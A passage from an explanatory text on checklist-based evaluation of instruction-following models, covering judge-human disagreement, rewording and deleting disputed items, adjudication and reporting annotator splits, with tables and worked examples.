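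*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) gives good reasons not to conclude that a checklist item is bad just because it pulls scores away from human ratings. The researchers had GPT-4o write checklists for InFoBench, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, used them to rate responses from 1 to 5. They then removed items one at a time. They called an item negative if removing it brought the model's rating closer to the human one, and positive if removing it moved the rating further away.

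On inspection, they judged over 85% of the negative items they examined to be usable. They also compared 158 generated items with the ones that experts had written for InFoBench:

| Generated items | Number | Also in the experts' checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56 | 29 (52%) |
| Negative | 102 | 75 (74%) |

The items that worsened the match with human ratings were more likely to be ones that experts had also written. The researchers suggest that the human ratings are inconsistent, which is plausible because the correlation they cite for the three human raters is only 0.353 on the Easy Set and 0.519 on the Hard Set. Someone who gives a recommendation letter a single score may well overlook that it is 50 words too long, but the letter will fail a checklist item on length.

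The judge may also have made errors, since a small model can misapply a good item. With a stronger judge, some of the negative items might have been positive. Most of the effects were also small. Under either explanation, deleting the negative items would remove many real requirements from the checklist. Before deleting one, a builder should check whether the prompt supports it and whether a person applying it reaches the same verdict as the judge.

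### Using disagreement to rewrite items

Disagreement can also show which items need rewording. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues tested this in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (August 2026), using a 21-item checklist for studies that follow groups of people over time. Five language models applied the checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder that human experts had already assessed.

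One item asked whether a paper reported the number of cases per class for all the statistical models it tested. The language models often answered yes after finding the numbers for some of these models, while the experts required them for all. The researchers split this item into one question about the final statistical model and one about all of them. They deleted an item on whether there was a plot for each model, which had only about 10% agreement for the same reason. They also deleted three other items, made several others more specific, and discussed the changes with eight experts.

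| Measure on the same papers | Old checklist | New checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa, five models and one human rating | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa, GPT-5 mini and the human rating | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation of total scores, GPT-5 mini and the human rating | 0.63 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 mini agreed more with the experts on single items but less on which papers were better overall, while the rank correlation rose for the other four models. GPT-5 mini's result shows that better agreement on items does not guarantee a better ranking, which is what most benchmark users want.

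The improvement in kappa also has several possible causes. Deleting the items with the most disagreement raises average agreement even if the rewording does nothing, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. The experts didn't reassess the 38 papers with the new checklist. Instead, the researchers transferred the old answers to the new items where they could, so some of the human answers are to slightly different questions. Five of the six raters behind Fleiss' kappa are language models, so it mostly measures how much the models agree with one another.

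The method should transfer well to instruction following, where people and judges also differ over partial compliance. If a notice gives the day of the shutoff but only the starting time, a judge may pass the item on "the day and hours" while a person fails it. Their disagreement shows that the item should ask whether the notice gives the day, the starting time and the ending time.

However, rewriting an item to increase agreement can change what it tests. Annotators would agree more often if the item on alarm became "Does the notice avoid the words 'urgent', 'danger' and 'emergency'?" But an alarming notice that tells residents to fill every container before it is too late would then pass. Van der Kuil and colleagues could limit their items to what a paper explicitly reports because their checklist is about reporting. A checklist for a user's request has to keep the user's meaning, even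 if people find it harder to agree on.

### Adjudicating, deleting or reporting the split

When annotators still disagree after rewording, the builder can have someone decide, delete the item, or keep it and publish the disagreement.

Adjudication works best when one annotator has made a mistake. A third person can settle a disagreement about whether a notice has under 80 words by counting them. When annotators disagree about whether the notice is alarming, a third person adds only one more opinion, but the published label will look as certain as the word count. A paper should report agreement before adjudication, as *IF-RewardBench* does, and ideally release the original labels too.

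Deleting disputed items gives the cleanest labels. *RAR^2* (2026), a method that trains models with rubrics as rewards, drops a criterion for a given response if the verdicts on it appear unreliable. To test these decisions, two experts labeled each item "pass", "fail" or "drop", and a third settled disagreements. Items that the method drops stay in the total and count as correct only if the experts also chose "drop", so the method can't improve its result by discarding every difficult item. Most benchmarks that delete disputed items lack this safeguard.

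Deleting the items that annotators disagree on can make a set more reliable but less representative. In an invented example, a set has 800 items on format and length, on which two annotators agree 95% of the time, and 200 on tone and meaning, on which they agree 70% of the time. Model A satisfies 95% of the format and length items and 60% of the tone and meaning items. Model B satisfies 90% and 85%. Within each group, each model does equally well on the deleted and remaining items.

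| | Format and length | Tone and meaning | Annotators agree | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 800 | 200 | 90% | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the items they disagreed on | 760 | 140 | 100% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Without any items on tone and meaning | 800 | 0 | 95% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

Model B is better on the full set, but Model A overtakes it on both reduced sets. Users asked for the right tone just as often as before, but the reduced sets give it less weight or none.

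The 100% in the second row is also misleading. Suppose 120 of the 200 items on tone and meaning are so ambiguous that each annotator might as well toss a coin. The two annotators will disagree on about 60, which the builder deletes, and agree by chance on the other 60, which stay. A new pair of annotators would agree on only about 79% of the remaining items in that group.

Deleting disputed constraints from the checklist itself has a similar effect. In the earlier example with ten easy and ten hard constraints, two independent searches both found about eight of the easy ones but only one of the hard ones. A rule that keeps only what both found, like the one in *RubricBench*, removes invented items and personal preferences, but it would also discard most of the hard constraints that either search found. It would be better for a third person to check each unshared item against the prompt.

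The last option is to keep the disputed items and report the split. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs on average (Fleiss' kappa of 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8%. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation. The researchers kept the disputed pairs and treated 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels.

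That limit is too low. A model that always chose the majority's preference would agree with all three experts on 57.8% of the pairs and with two of the three on the rest. It would therefore match a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time, and the majority label every time. Publishing the split is still useful, because readers can see that a gap of a few points means less for the arts than for law.

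For a checklist, the builder can use each annotator's verdicts to calculate a separate set of model scores. If Model A leads on one annotator's verdicts and Model B leads on the other's, the paper should report that the ranking depends on the annotator, since a single adjudicated score would not show this.
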